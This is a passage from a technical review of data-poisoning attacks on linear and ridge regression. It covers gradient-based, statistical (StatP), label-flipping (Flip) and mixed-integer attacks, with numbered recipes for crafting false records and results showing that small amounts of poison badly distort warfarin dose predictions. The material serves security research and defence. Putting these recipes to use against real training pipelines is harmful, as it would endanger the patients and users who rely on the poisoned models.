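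$$\frac{\partial W}{\partial y_c}\approx\frac2n\Delta_c,\qquad \frac{\partial W}{\partial x_c}\approx\frac2n\bigl[r_c(w-w_0)-\Delta_c w\bigr].$$

A poisoning point reinforces the shift already under way. The terms with $\Delta_c$ move the point perpendicular to the poisoned line, in the direction that line has already moved. If the poisoned line lies between the point and the clean line, the remaining term, $r_c(w-w_0)$, moves the features toward values where the two lines are farther apart.

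For the features, Jagielski and colleagues print the formula $\frac2n\Delta_c(w_0-2w)$, which is correct only if the poisoning point's response lies on the clean line. For a point that shifts the fit, the formula can have the wrong sign. In the patient example, following it would move the record away from the corner at (1, 0), even though the damage is still increasing toward the edge. The error affects their explanation but not the attack, which uses the full gradient.

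The sign of the response gradient depends on which way the poisoned model has moved at $x_c$, which is how several poisoning points come to move the line in the same direction. If the other points have already raised the line at $x_c$, the gradient pushes this point's response up too, even if it started below the clean line. If all the poisoning points start on the clean line, the gradient is zero, so the attack has to start with responses off that line.

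For OLS and ridge regression, responses end up at 0 or 1 because the attacker is maximizing a convex function. With the features fixed, the fitted parameters depend linearly on the responses, so the squared error is convex in the responses. A convex function on a box reaches its maximum at a corner, so the attacker can always do at least as well by setting every response to 0 or 1.

No such rule applies to the features. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that ridge regression favors corners because its loss is convex, but that convexity is in the model's parameters and does not determine how the damage depends on the poisoning features. In the earlier one-feature example, the damage peaked when the points were $\sqrt{1/\alpha}$ standard deviations from the center and then fell. A feature spread evenly between 0 and 1 extends about 1.7 standard deviations from its center. With residuals of fixed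 size, the points would therefore reach the edge of this range before the damage peaked whenever $\alpha$ is below 1/3. Jagielski and colleagues tested only poisoning rates of 20% or less, which are all below this threshold. At higher rates, or with features bunched near the center of the box, the most damaging position may be inside the box.

### Local optima and computing cost

Gradient ascent finds a point that no small change can improve, which may be far from the best one. In the patient example, it stopped at (1, 0) with an error of 0.040, but a record at (0, 1) would produce an error of 0.065. The attacker would have found that record by starting from the same middle patient with a dose of 1 instead of 0.

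More poisoning points create more of these traps. Suppose a model predicts the same constant for everyone and the clean responses average 0.45. Ten poisoning points with response 0 pull the constant down with a total force of 4.5. Switching one of them to 1 weakens the downward pull to 3.5, but switching all ten produces an upward pull of 5.5. An algorithm that changes one point at a time, or moves all ten by a small amount, will never make the switch.

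Bilevel problems are NP-hard in general, even when the learner's own problem is convex, so no known method solves all of them efficiently. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues (2023) suggest restarting from several initial points, which helps but doesn't guarantee finding the true maximum. Until an exact solver finds that maximum, the damage done by a gradient attack is only a lower bound on what an attacker could do. A defense may withstand the attack only because the attack reached a poor local optimum.

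The other limitation is the computation needed to invert the Hessian, which takes time proportional to $d^3$ and memory proportional to $d^2$ for a model with $d$ fitted parameters. This is rarely a serious obstacle for linear regression. Even for the housing data, which have the most features of the datasets Jagielski and colleagues used, a computer inverts the matrix in a fraction of a second. The attack on ridge regression still took 337 seconds on these data, probably because it updates the poisoning points in turn and has to refit the model after every trial step.

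The inverse Hessian is hard to compute for neural networks. One network that Carnerero-Cano and colleagues attacked in 2023 has 198,785 parameters, so its Hessian $H$ has about 40 billion entries. An attacker can avoid storing $H$ by solving $Hv=g$ with the conjugate gradient method, which only needs products of $H$ with a vector. But the model must be trained almost to its exact minimum, because the derivation assumes that the gradient of the training loss is zero. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice et al., 2017) warns that the attack's gradient can be inaccurate if training stops too early.

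### Differentiating the training run instead

Muñoz-González and colleagues avoided both problems by differentiating the training procedure itself, and were the first to attack neural networks this way. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues use the same idea in their 2026 stealth attack, whose objective also favors poisoning points that avoid detection.

Suppose the learner takes $T$ gradient steps of size $\eta$ on half the loss, so that the Hessian is exactly $H$:

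$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\nabla F(\theta_t),\qquad F=\tfrac12\mathcal L.$$

Each step is a simple formula involving the poisoning points, so the chain rule applies to the whole run. Reverse-mode differentiation works through it from the end, as backpropagation does in a neural network. It starts with $u_T=g$, the gradient of the damage at the final parameters, and computes

$$u_t=(I-\eta H)\,u_{t+1},\qquad \frac{\partial W}{\partial x_c}=-\eta\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}B_t^\top u_{t+1}.$$

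The vector $u_t$ measures how much the final damage would change if the parameters at step $t$ were slightly different. The matrix $B_t$ is the derivative of $\nabla F(\theta_t)$ with respect to $x_c$. For linear regression, it is $M$ stacked on $w^\top$, both divided by $N$. Each term in the sum is the poisoning point's effect through one training step.

This procedure never inverts $H$, but it approximates the inverse. Once training has settled, $B_t$ barely changes from step to step, and the sum contains the series

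$$\eta\bigl[I+(I-\eta H)+(I-\eta H)^2+\cdots\bigr]=H^{-1},$$

which is the matrix version of the geometric series. Shaban, Cheng and colleagues (2018), in *Truncated Back-propagation for Bilevel Optimization*, proved this connection in a general setting. They also studied a shortcut that trains for the full $T$ steps but works backward through only the last $K$. If the loss curves upward in every direction and the steps are small enough, the error from this shortcut shrinks exponentially as $K$ grows. *Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems* (2026) gives a bound of the same form and notes that the early steps then need not be stored.

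The cost of each method depends on the number of fitted parameters $d$, the number of training steps and the number of poisoning values $P$ being optimized. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues' 2023 comparison gives the following orders of magnitude, where $T_{\text{full}}$ is the number of steps needed to train to the minimum and $\kappa$ is the ratio of the Hessian's largest to smallest curvature:

| Method | Time per gradient | Needs a fully trained model |
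|---|---|---|
| Invert the Hessian | $d^3$ | Yes |
| Conjugate gradient | $(T_{\text{full}}+\sqrt\kappa)\,d$ | Yes |
| Reverse mode | $Td$ | No |
| Forward mode | $PTd$ | No |

Forward mode computes the derivatives during training, so it does not need to store the training run, but it takes more computation for each value the attacker wants to adjust. Reverse mode computes the derivatives for all the values in one backward pass, which let Carnerero-Cano and colleagues optimize 350 color images (more than a million values) at once in 2023. Reverse mode normally stores the parameters from every training step, but Muñoz-González and colleagues avoid this by retracing the steps backward from the final model.

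The 2026 attack moves poisoning points together in batches of 19 to 740, depending on the dataset. Against linear regression, it updates each batch 50 to 120 times, clipping the points to the allowed range after each update. It then holds that batch fixed and starts on the next. This is much faster than refitting the model after each point moves, but it loses the advantage of revisiting earlier points.

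Avoiding the inverse saves little computation for linear regression, because the 2026 paper's datasets have at most 88 features and the exact calculation would be easy. Shaban and colleagues also conclude that conjugate gradient is preferable to truncated backpropagation when the exact fit is available, as it is for OLS and ridge regression. The benefit of reverse mode is that the same code works for neural networks, which the 2026 paper also attacks.

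Stopping training early also changes which model is under attack. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues use only 30 to 70 steps for linear regression, and they train the victim's model with the same number of steps and step size. The gradient is therefore exact for that model, but the model is not quite OLS. Starting from zero, gradient descent covers a fraction $1-(1-\eta s^2)^T$ of the distance to the OLS solution along a direction in which the features have variance $s^2$. With their settings for the loan data, a step size of $\eta=0.1$ and $T=30$ steps, this fraction is 96% when the variance is 1 but only 26% when it is 0.1.

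Early stopping thus acts much like a ridge penalty, even with the explicit penalty set to zero, and shrinks the weights along directions in which the features vary little. A fully fitted OLS model could be more vulnerable than the undefended results suggest, and an attacker who computed gradients from such a short run would underestimate the damage possible along those directions.

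## How much damage the attacks do, and how much knowledge they need

Most evidence on the damage from gradient attacks on undefended linear regression comes from experiments by Jagielski and colleagues. In their most extreme result, poisoning raised the MSE to 155.7 times that of the clean model. On other data the damage was much smaller, and a simple method that runs in a fraction of a second sometimes did as much harm as the full optimization.

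### The 2018 experiments

The experiments used three datasets. For the health data, the model predicts each patient's dose from the warfarin records, which have 167 features after encoding. For the loan data, which come from the lending platform Lending Club, it predicts the interest rate from 89 features. For the house data, it predicts the sale price from 275 features.

Jagielski and colleagues took 1,400 records from each dataset and divided them equally among training, validation and test sets, which gave about 467 clean training records. They attacked ridge regression and LASSO at poisoning rates from 4% (about 19 false records) to 20% (about 117) and averaged the results over five runs.

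Their baseline adapts the 2015 attack of Xiao and colleagues to regression. It starts with random copies of clean records and replaces each response $y$ with $1-y$. It then optimizes only the features, with the aim of raising the learner's loss on the clean training data. Jagielski and colleagues changed three things about it:

- The starting response can be 0 or 1, whichever is further from $y$. They call this a boundary flip.
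- The gradient steps can move the response as well as the features.
- The objective can be the error on the validation set.

For LASSO at a poisoning rate of 20%, the combinations they report gave these test errors:

| Starting response | Values optimized | Objective | MSE, house | MSE, loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1-y$ (baseline) | Features | Training | 0.054 | 0.027 |
| 0 or 1 | Features | Training | 0.172 | 0.033 |
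| $1-y$ | Features and response | Training | 0.052 | 0.029 |
| 0 or 1 | Features and response | Training | 0.172 | 0.032 |
| $1-y$ | Features and response | Validation | 0.369 | – |
| 0 or 1 | Features and response | Validation | – | 0.038 |

Boundary flips alone more than tripled the damage on the house data because they put the false prices further from the true ones. For a house with a price of 0.4, the baseline gives the false record a price of 0.6, which is 0.2 away, and leaves it there because it optimizes only the features. A boundary flip gives the record a price of 1, which is three times as far away.

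Optimizing the response made almost no difference under the training objective. This is surprising, because the boundary flips show that extreme responses did much more damage. The gradient steps evidently stalled before reaching such responses.

Switching the attack's objective from training error to validation error produced the largest single gain. On the house data, it raised the MSE from 0.052 to 0.369, probably because a model with 275 features and 467 clean records can still fit those records fairly well while getting worse on others, so the training error poorly reflects the damage. On the loan data, the same switch raised the MSE by 17.5% for LASSO and 30.4% for ridge regression. Jagielski and colleagues say that optimizing the response also matters a lot, but their LASSO tables show a clear benefit only when it is combined with the validation objective. The two effects can't be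 separated because no run in the tables used that objective and optimized only the features.

An MSE of 0.369 is very high for prices between 0 and 1, because a model that predicted 0.5 for every house would have an MSE of at most 0.25. The attack reached this MSE at a poisoning rate of 12%, and adding more false records did not raise it further.

### What the headline figures mean

Jagielski and colleagues call whichever combination did best on a given dataset and model OptP. Across the three datasets and two models, five of the six winners used boundary flips, five optimized the response, and three used the validation objective. An OptP result is therefore the maximum over several attacks. An attacker would have to find the best combination by experimenting on their own model, and a wrong choice could eliminate most of the damage. On the house data, the best LASSO attack did 6.83 times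 as much damage as the baseline.

The paper does not name the experiment that produced the factor of 155.7. It is probably LASSO on the house data, which would make the clean MSE about 0.0024. For ridge regression on the same data, the factor was 60.

These ratios depend heavily on how well a line fits the clean data. The loan data are far from linear, so their MSE is high even without poison, and the attacks did less well there. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that poisoning points have more effect when the clean data lie close to the regression line, because the attacker can then place the points further from the rest of the data. But by the formula given earlier, scatter does not reduce the shift in OLS or ridge regression. Scatter does raise the clean MSE, which lowers the ratio, but this can explain only part of the difference, because the poisoned MSE was also about ten times lower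 on the loan data than on the house data.

Weerasinghe, Erfani and colleagues (2020) found the same contrast independently in *Defending Regression Learners Against Poisoning Attacks*. They ran the gradient attack against ridge regression on the house and loan data, with 840 training records from each. They also used simulated data on the stability of an electrical grid and a small computer hardware dataset with 125 training records and six features. The attack did far more damage to the house and hardware models than to the loan and grid models. Boundary flips did more damage than $1-y$ on all four datasets, though only slightly more on the hardware data.

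The size of the damage in this test is less clear. Weerasinghe and colleagues report that boundary-flip attacks raised the MSE by 25.6% on the house data and by 0.5% on the loan data. But they also report that one defense cut the house model's MSE by 87%, and fully undoing a 25.6% rise would cut it by only about 20%. The reported increases make sense if 25.6 and 0.5 are multiples of the clean MSE instead of percentages. The MSE would then have risen by 25.6 times its clean value on the house data and by half its clean value on the loan data.

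### The effect on warfarin doses

Jagielski and colleagues also calculated what their attack would do to patients. They compared the doses predicted by the clean and poisoned models at a poisoning rate of 20%:

| Share of patients | Ridge: dose changes by at least | LASSO: dose changes by at least |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 32% | 37% |
| 75% | 88% | 93% |
| 50% | 151% | 139% |
| 25% | 274% | 224% |
| 10% | 460% | 359% |

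Doses change by at least 93% for three quarters of the patients and by at least 359% for one in ten. The paper's summary wrongly gives 93% as the average change for three quarters of the patients and 359% as the maximum.

A dose cannot fall by more than 100% unless the model predicts a negative number, so the poisoned models would more than double the dose for at least half of the patients. An increase of 139% would raise the median weekly dose from 30 mg to about 72 mg. At a poisoning rate of 8%, half of the patients would still see their dose change by about 75% or more.

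Even 8% is several times what the average member of the warfarin consortium contributed. The results for a single dishonest contributor come from a different attack, which Müller and colleagues designed for an attacker who knows much less.

### Two attacks without gradients

The first of the cheaper attacks is StatP, the statistical attack of Jagielski and colleagues. It works as follows:

1. Estimate the mean and covariance of the training data, and draw $p$ random records from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance.
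2. Round every feature to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer.
3. Query the model for its prediction at each record, and set the response to the opposite end of the range.

Rounding gives the records high leverage, and the last step gives them large residuals. That step sets the false response to 0 wherever the model predicts a high value and to 1 wherever it predicts a low value, so the points all tend to flatten the fit even though the attack doesn't coordinate them. Like the gradient attack, StatP can produce records with invalid categories.

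Müller and colleagues object that StatP requires access to a trained model, which an attacker may not have before the training data are complete. Access is more plausible when the owner regularly retrains a model that is already in use. Their own attack, Flip, uses no model at all:

1. For each record in a substitute dataset, measure the distance from its response to the further end of the allowed range.
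2. Select the $p$ records with the largest distances. These are the records whose responses are already near one end.
3. Copy their features and move their responses to the other end.

In the earlier example of three patients with doses of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.6, Flip would select the lightest patient and change that patient's dose from 0.1 to 1. This produces (0, 1), the more damaging record that the gradient attack missed when it started from a dose of 0.

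The effects of Flip's points also tend to reinforce one another. If most responses are low, Flip raises nearly all the ones it selects, which moves the whole fit up. If the responses are spread evenly, it raises low ones and lowers high ones, which flattens the fit. But Flip leaves the features unchanged, so its points gain no extra leverage.

### Cheap attacks compared with optimization

OptP generally did more damage than StatP in the 2018 experiments, but StatP raised the MSE 11% higher than OptP did for LASSO on the loan data. The two did about equally well against ridge regression on the health and loan data. Jagielski and colleagues also ran both attacks on a dataset of benign and malicious PDF files, where a regression model predicts a label of 0 or 1. There, StatP did 40% better than OptP and the baseline against ridge regression.

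In these exceptions, the gradient attack did less damage than StatP, even though StatP's points lie inside the feasible box and an optimizer with full knowledge could have chosen them. The optimizer was maximizing the error on a different sample, which could explain a shortfall on test data, but a gap of 40% more likely means that the gradient search settled on a poor local optimum. The comparison even favored OptP, since it was the best of several combinations and StatP was a single method.

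StatP is much faster than OptP. On the house data, OptP took 408 seconds for LASSO, while StatP took about 0.1 seconds. On the loan data, OptP took 160 seconds for LASSO, while StatP took about 0.01 seconds. But few attackers would mind waiting seven minutes, so for models of this size, StatP's main advantage is that it requires less knowledge.

Müller and colleagues tested Flip on 26 datasets with 2 to 248 features. They split each dataset into 25% substitute data for the attacker, 60% training data and 15% test data. They attacked four linear and three nonlinear models, and chose each model's settings by cross-validation on the poisoned data, as an unsuspecting user would. Adding 4% poison roughly doubled the MSE of most models. The exceptions were support vector regression and Huber regression, a linear method whose loss grows more slowly than squared error for large residuals.

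They also simulated an average member of the warfarin consortium by adding 2% poison to the warfarin data. They measured the mean absolute error, the average size of the residuals regardless of sign, and the share of patients whose predicted dose was within 20% of the correct one:

| Model | Error, clean | Error, poisoned | Fall in acceptable doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge | 8.49 | 10.99 | 22% |
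| LASSO | 8.49 | 11.20 | 22% |
| Elastic net | 8.52 | 11.07 | 21% |
| Neural network | 10.05 | 12.33 | 11% |
| Huber regression | 8.40 | 8.46 | None |

Jagielski and colleagues measure dose changes from the clean model's prediction, not from the correct dose, so their figures are not comparable with these errors. Still, reducing acceptable doses by about a fifth is a lot of harm for an attacker who adds 2% poison and knows nothing about the model. The result for Huber regression shows a weakness of such a simple attack. Flip's records combine ordinary features with extreme responses, so the fitted model stays far from them and their residuals remain large. A method that gives large residuals less influence can remove most of the records' effect.

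### Why StatP hardly affects a neural network

When Müller and colleagues used StatP to add 10% poison, a neural network's MSE rose only from 0.051 to 0.055. Their two other nonlinear models were about as resistant.

StatP puts its points in the corners of the box, where there are few real records. A linear model has only one slope for each feature, so false responses in the corners change its predictions everywhere. A nonlinear model, however, can learn the false responses in the corners and still predict correctly where the real records are. Flip avoids this problem because its records have the features of real ones. A model that learns a dose of 1 for a false patient will also predict too high a dose for real patients with similar features.

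Müller and colleagues conclude that Flip consistently outperforms StatP. Their comparison across the 26 datasets averages the errors of all seven models, including the three that StatP barely affects. This average therefore does not show which attack is stronger against linear regression, where StatP has the advantage of higher leverage.

### Attacks built on substitute data

An attacker who has never seen the training data can run the same optimization on similar data and hope that the resulting points also work on the real model. Security researchers call this transfer. Jagielski and colleagues tested it by computing poisoning points on a substitute training set and adding them to the original one. They then divided the resulting MSE by that of the attack computed on the original data. Ratios above 1 mean that the transferred attack did more damage:

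| Dataset | OptP, LASSO | OptP, ridge | StatP, LASSO | StatP, ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 1.09 | 1.30 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Loan | 1.03 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 0.99 |
| House | 1.78 | 0.48 | 1.03 | 0.89 |

StatP's ratios are all close to 1, as one would expect, because it uses only the mean, the covariance and the model's predictions. The transferred OptP attack did more damage than the original in five of six cases. (Jagielski and colleagues mention a loss of 3% on LASSO, but their table has gains on all three datasets.)

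Knowing less should not help an attacker, because someone with the real training data could have used the transferred points too. The ratio of 1.78 is therefore further evidence that the original attack did much less damage than it could have. If that attack is the one with an MSE of 0.369, the transferred version reached about 0.66. Chance differences between the five runs may explain some of the smaller gains.

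Ridge regression on the house data is the one clear failure. There, the transferred attack produced less than half the MSE of the original, and Jagielski and colleagues don't explain why. If the original raised the MSE by a factor of 60, the transferred attack still raised it by a factor of about 29.

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) finds that, for classifiers, transfer depends mainly on how inherently vulnerable the target model is and how complex the model used to compute the attack is. Jagielski and colleagues varied neither, since their attacker used the same learning algorithm as the victim.

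Their substitute data were also unusually good because they came from the same dataset as the training data, as did those of Müller and colleagues. A real attacker might have to use records from another hospital, with different patients and recording practices. Neither experiment shows how much damage the attacks would do with such data.

### Does Nopt do more damage?

*With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience* presents Nopt as a stronger version of the 2018 gradient attack. It keeps the same search procedure but changes the objective. Let $L$ be the sum of squared errors on a set of points, ignoring any penalty, with $D$ the clean training data and $D_p$ the poisoning points. Nopt maximizes

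$$E=\left|\frac{L(D\cup D_p)}{L(D)}-\frac{n+p}{n}\right|.$$

$E$ is about zero when the added points are distributed like the clean data, and large when they make the training data harder to fit.

At a poisoning rate of 20%, the paper reports a higher MSE for Nopt than for the 2018 attack on all four datasets, with each of the four types of regression. The difference is smallest for ridge regression on the warfarin data (0.145 against 0.134) and largest for OLS on data from a bike-sharing service (0.16 against 0.04). But these figures apparently measure error on the training data, including the poisoning points, because the paper describes the attack's aim as raising the final model's error on the training set. It also reports an MSE of about $10^{-19}$ for some defended models on data where the clean model's MSE is 0.015, which is plausible only for points that the model was fitted to.

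The poisoned points could account for most of such an MSE. If 20% of the training points are poisoned and the model misses each of them by 0.7, they contribute $0.2\times0.7^2\approx0.098$ to the average, nearly all of the 0.10 that Nopt reached for LASSO on the house data.

For a single point added to an OLS fit, the effect of the new objective can be worked out exactly. Let $r$ be the point's residual from the clean line, and let $h_0$ be its distance measure from the formula for the shift. If $L(D)$ is the clean model's loss, it is a constant, so the attacker is maximizing the total loss after refitting. This loss rises by

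$$\frac{r^2}{1+h_0}=\underbrace{\frac{r^2h_0}{(1+h_0)^2}}_{\text{error on clean points}}+\underbrace{\frac{r^2}{(1+h_0)^2}}_{\text{error on the false point}}.$$

The share of the increase that falls on the clean points is $h_0/(1+h_0)$, which is the false point's leverage. With a leverage of 0.05, 95% of the increase in Nopt's objective comes from the model's error on the false point itself. For a given residual, the total increase is larger when the leverage is lower. Maximizing the objective can therefore select points that are easy to spot and do little harm.

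Two tables also report the same numbers under different labels. One lists them as results for OLS, ridge regression and LASSO at a poisoning rate of 20%, and the other as results for LASSO at 4%, 12% and 20%. At least one table must be mislabeled. Nopt may still be a strong attack, but showing that it does more damage than the earlier attack would require a comparison on clean test data.

### Is bilevel optimization necessary?

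*The Hammer and the Nut* argues that an attacker can poison a linear classifier without bilevel optimization. Its method, BetaPoisoning, looks for the features most typical of one class and labels them as another. The attacker blends a few random examples of the class, such as images of the digit 4, into a single image. The attacker then uses gradient steps to adjust the weights in the blend until the image lies where examples of that class are most densely packed.

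This method requires sample data, but the attacker doesn't need to know the model or train one. The attacker also has fewer values to optimize. About 15 weights were enough for 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, and about 30 for color photographs with 3,072 values.

The experiments compared BetaPoisoning with gradient attacks on linear support vector machines and logistic regression, using 300 or 400 clean training images. BetaPoisoning did comparable damage, and more when the models had weaker regularization. BetaPoisoning produced 100 false digits in about 11 seconds, while the gradient attacks took two to eight minutes. The difference was greatest for logistic regression on photographs, where the gradient attack took about two to five hours to produce 75 images and BetaPoisoning took less than 10 seconds.

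The BetaPoisoning heuristic is effective because it makes the two classes overlap, and a linear boundary cannot separate overlapping classes. In an illustration with two features, it chose points in a very different region from the one where the bilevel objective was highest, so it is not just a faster way of finding the same points.

The argument applies only partly to linear regression, where extreme points influence the fit more than they do in these classifiers, so an attacker who keeps to the densest part of the data loses leverage. Flip is the closest counterpart for regression, since it also puts false responses on typical features, and it did considerable damage with 2% poison.

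The regression results so far suggest that optimization is often unnecessary but can greatly increase the damage on some data. StatP matched or beat OptP in several of the 2018 comparisons. But for LASSO on the house data, the best gradient attack raised the MSE to more than twice the level that boundary flips reached with the training objective. The boundary-flip figures also include gradient steps on the features. A direct test would measure the damage from the same starting points before and after optimization, but Jagielski and colleagues report only the damage afterward.

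## Attacks by exact and mixed-integer optimization

Gradient ascent can stop well short of the most damaging attack, so operations researchers have instead rewritten the attacker's and learner's problems as a single optimization problem and given it to a general-purpose solver. This has produced stronger attacks, but researchers have proved that an attack is the strongest possible only for small problems.

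### Turning two levels into one

Ridge regression has exactly one best fit, and it is the only place where the gradient of the learner's loss is zero. The attacker can therefore replace the learner's minimization with the zero-gradient equations, which the gradient attack also uses. The weights $w$ and the constant $b$ become variables alongside the poisoning features:

$$\max_{x_1,\dots,x_p,\,w,\,b}\;\frac1n\sum_{i\in D}\bigl(w^\top x_i+b-y_i\bigr)^2$$

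subject to

$$\sum_{i\in D\cup D_p}\bigl(w^\top x_i+b-y_i\bigr)x_i+\frac{N\lambda}{2}w=0,\qquad \sum_{i\in D\cup D_p}\bigl(w^\top x_i+b-y_i\bigr)=0,$$

with every poisoning point in the feasible box. This is called a single-level reformulation, and it is exact. It also works for OLS when the fit is unique.

For the three patients and one false record with body weight $u$ and dose $v$, the OLS equations are

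$$4b+1.5w+uw=1.2+v,\qquad 1.5b+1.25w+ub+u^2w=0.85+uv.$$

The products of unknowns, such as $uw$ and $u^2w$, make the problem non-convex, so it can have several local optima.

A local solver changes $u$, $w$ and $b$ together, and the equations only have to hold when it finishes, whereas gradient ascent refits the model after every step. The solver's extra freedom may lead it to a better attack, but it can still stop at a local optimum.

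A global solver also computes an upper bound on the damage. It solves an easier version of the problem with looser constraints, then divides the variables' ranges into smaller pieces and repeats the calculation on each. Once the bound equals the damage from the best attack found, that attack is proven optimal.

The patient example is small enough to bound the maximum error by hand. By the earlier limit for OLS, poison whose squared residuals average $r^2$ raises the error on the clean training data by at most $\alpha r^2/4$. Here $\alpha$ is 1/3, and the largest residual in the box is 0.85, at body weight 0 and dose 1. No false record can therefore push the error above $0.005+0.0602=0.0652$. The record (0, 1) reaches 0.0647, which is within 1% of the optimum. Gradient ascent from the middle patient stopped at 0.040.

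### Optimizing the numerical features

*Design of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression Using Bilevel Optimization* (Şuvak, Anjos and colleagues, 2021; revised as a book chapter in 2026) applies the single-level reformulation to linear regression with a ridge penalty. The attacker chooses the numerical features of the poisoning points to maximize the MSE on the clean training data. The responses and the categorical features keep their starting values.

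Knitro, a commercial solver, solves the problem, but only to local optimality. One version of the attack optimizes all the poisoning points at once. Another optimizes them in batches, adding each finished batch to the training data before starting the next, which gives the solver new chances to escape a poor local optimum.

*Generating Poisoning Attacks Against Ridge Regression Models with Categorical Features* (Guedes-Ayala, Schewe and colleagues, 2025) reports that the solver's attacks were stronger than the benchmark gradient attack in almost all cases. In those cases the gradient attack did less damage than was possible, but a local solver cannot establish how much damage an attack could do at most.

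Fixing the responses also restricts the attack. Responses of 0 and 1 are enough for the worst attack, so a solver could treat each response as a binary variable. Guedes-Ayala and colleagues fix the responses too, to keep the comparison with earlier work fair.

### Categorical features

One-hot encoding gives each category its own 0-or-1 column, but gradient steps produce fractional values. An attacker can round these at the end, though the rounded record may do much less damage. Şuvak and colleagues tried rounding and saw no improvement, so they left the categories unchanged.

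Guedes-Ayala and colleagues instead make every such column a binary variable and require the columns of each categorical feature to add up to 1. A group of variables of which at most one can be nonzero is called a special ordered set of type 1 (SOS-1). The binary variables make the problem mixed-integer, meaning that some variables are continuous and others must be whole numbers.

The number of possible category combinations grows quickly with the number of categorical features. The house data in this study have 19 such features and the health data have 38. Even with only two categories per feature, there would be more than 500,000 possible combinations for a single false record in the house data and about 275 billion in the health data.

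### Why the weights need bounds

A global solver deals with a product $z=uw$ by replacing it with linear inequalities, and these require limits on both factors. If $u$ lies between 0 and 1 and $w$ between $-B$ and $B$, they are

$$-Bu\le z\le Bu,\qquad w-B(1-u)\le z\le w+B(1-u).$$

The inequalities are exact for a binary $u$, because $u=0$ forces $z=0$ and $u=1$ forces $z=w$. When $u$ is continuous, they only approximate the product. At $u=0.5$ and $w=0$, for example, the product is zero, but the inequalities allow any $z$ from $-B/2$ to $B/2$. Using a smaller $B$ or dividing the range into pieces improves the approximation.

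The learner's weights have no built-in limits, so Guedes-Ayala and colleagues derive limits from the idea that a fixed number of poisoning points can move a ridge fit only by a limited amount. Their formula contains the factor $\sigma/(\sigma^2+\lambda)$, where $\sigma$ is a singular value of the clean feature matrix and measures how far the data extend in some direction. The theorem takes $\sigma$ to be the largest singular value, but its proof uses the smallest.

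Neither version is valid in general, because the factor is largest at $\sigma=\sqrt\lambda$, which may lie between the smallest and largest singular values. With two or more one-hot features, the smallest singular value is zero, so the proof's version would force every weight to be zero. The limits on the constant $b$ are also wrong unless the features average zero. In the patient example, they would require $b$ to be at least 0.30, but adding the record (1, 0) gives a fit with $b=0.21$.

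A simpler argument gives a safe limit on the weights. A model with zero weights that always predicts the average response has a loss of at most 1/4, since responses lie between 0 and 1. The fitted model's loss, including the penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$, cannot be higher, so $\lVert w\rVert\le1/\sqrt{2\lambda}$. With $\lambda=0.1$, no weight can exceed about 2.2.

If the limits are too tight, the attacks a solver finds are still valid, but the limits may exclude stronger attacks and would undermine any proof of optimality.

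### A heuristic for larger data

Gurobi, a leading commercial solver, found a proven optimum for the full problem only with one poisoning point and no more than two features of each type. With up to three points, its initial solutions were no better than those from optimizing the numerical features locally. On data of the size used in earlier studies, it did not get past the first relaxation.

Guedes-Ayala and colleagues therefore use a heuristic:

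1. Put all the poisoning points into the training data, and optimize their numerical features in batches with Knitro while holding the other points fixed.
2. For each point, find the categories with the highest weights and those with the lowest. Choose the set that moves the model's prediction further from the point's false response.
3. Refit the model and keep the change only if the damage has increased.
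4. Optimize the numerical features again.

Step 1 improves on the earlier batch method, which did not account for the points it had yet to add. Step 2 takes little compute because it needs only the fitted weights, but it targets large residuals without accounting for leverage. A rare category with an ordinary weight might do more damage, since the clean data barely constrain that weight.

The experiments used 300 training and 500 test records from each dataset, averaged over ten random splits. The false responses were boundary flips. The study describes its poisoning rates as shares of the training records selected for copying, so they appear to be values of $\alpha$. The table compares the test MSE and running time with those of the method of Şuvak and colleagues:

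| Dataset | $\alpha$ | MSE, numerical only | MSE, with categories | Increase | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House | 0.04 | 0.0118 | 0.0125 | 5.2% | 13 → 18 |
| House | 0.08 | 0.0154 | 0.0163 | 6.0% | 14 → 19 |
| House | 0.20 | 0.0290 | 0.0304 | 4.6% | 15 → 22 |
| Health | 0.04 | 0.0041 | 0.0042 | 3.6% | 29 → 34 |
| Health | 0.08 | 0.0073 | 0.0075 | 2.7% | 30 → 37 |
| Health | 0.20 | 0.0254 | 0.0257 | 1.2% | 35 → 43 |

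The gains are modest, and on the house data the categories account for only part of them. With $\alpha=0.04$, the full method raised the training error on these data by 6.9%, and in a separate comparison the better batch method alone raised the MSE by 4.8%. On the health data, which have only three numerical features, the batch method made almost no difference, so nearly all of the gain came from the categories.

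The ridge penalty matters more, because a strong penalty limits how much a better search can increase the test error. These results use a penalty chosen by cross-validation on clean data. When Guedes-Ayala and colleagues lowered $\lambda$ to 0.1 on the house data, the average gain in test error rose to between 11% and 31%, depending on the amount of poison.

### Changing real responses within a budget

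An attacker may be able to alter existing records slightly but not add new ones. *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (Solla and Royset, 2026) models this by adding a change $\delta_i$ to each training response, subject to a total budget $\sum_i\delta_i^2\le c$, and leaving the features unchanged. The attacker knows all the training data and maximizes the error on an untainted validation set.

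For OLS and ridge regression, this problem can be solved exactly because the validation error is a convex quadratic function of the responses. Maximizing such a function over a ball is known as the trust-region subproblem, and efficient methods find its global optimum even though the problem is not convex.

Solla and Royset attack the elastic net, where this shortcut fails because weights switch between zero and nonzero as the responses change. Their method smooths the resulting kinks, computes gradients at several nearby points, and looks for a direction that increases the damage at all of them. It gradually reduces the smoothing.

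They tested it on synthetic data with 50 features and 100 training records. The budget of 100 allowed a typical change of 1 per response, about 17% of a typical response. They describe this as 3% of the size of the response vector, but that figure compares squared lengths.

| | Validation error | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 8.5 | – |
| Best of 2,000 random changes | 11.3 | 10.7 |
| Optimized changes, main method | 16.8–17.0 | 13.3–13.4 |
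| Optimized changes, alternative formulation | 16.0–16.1 | 12.7–12.8 |

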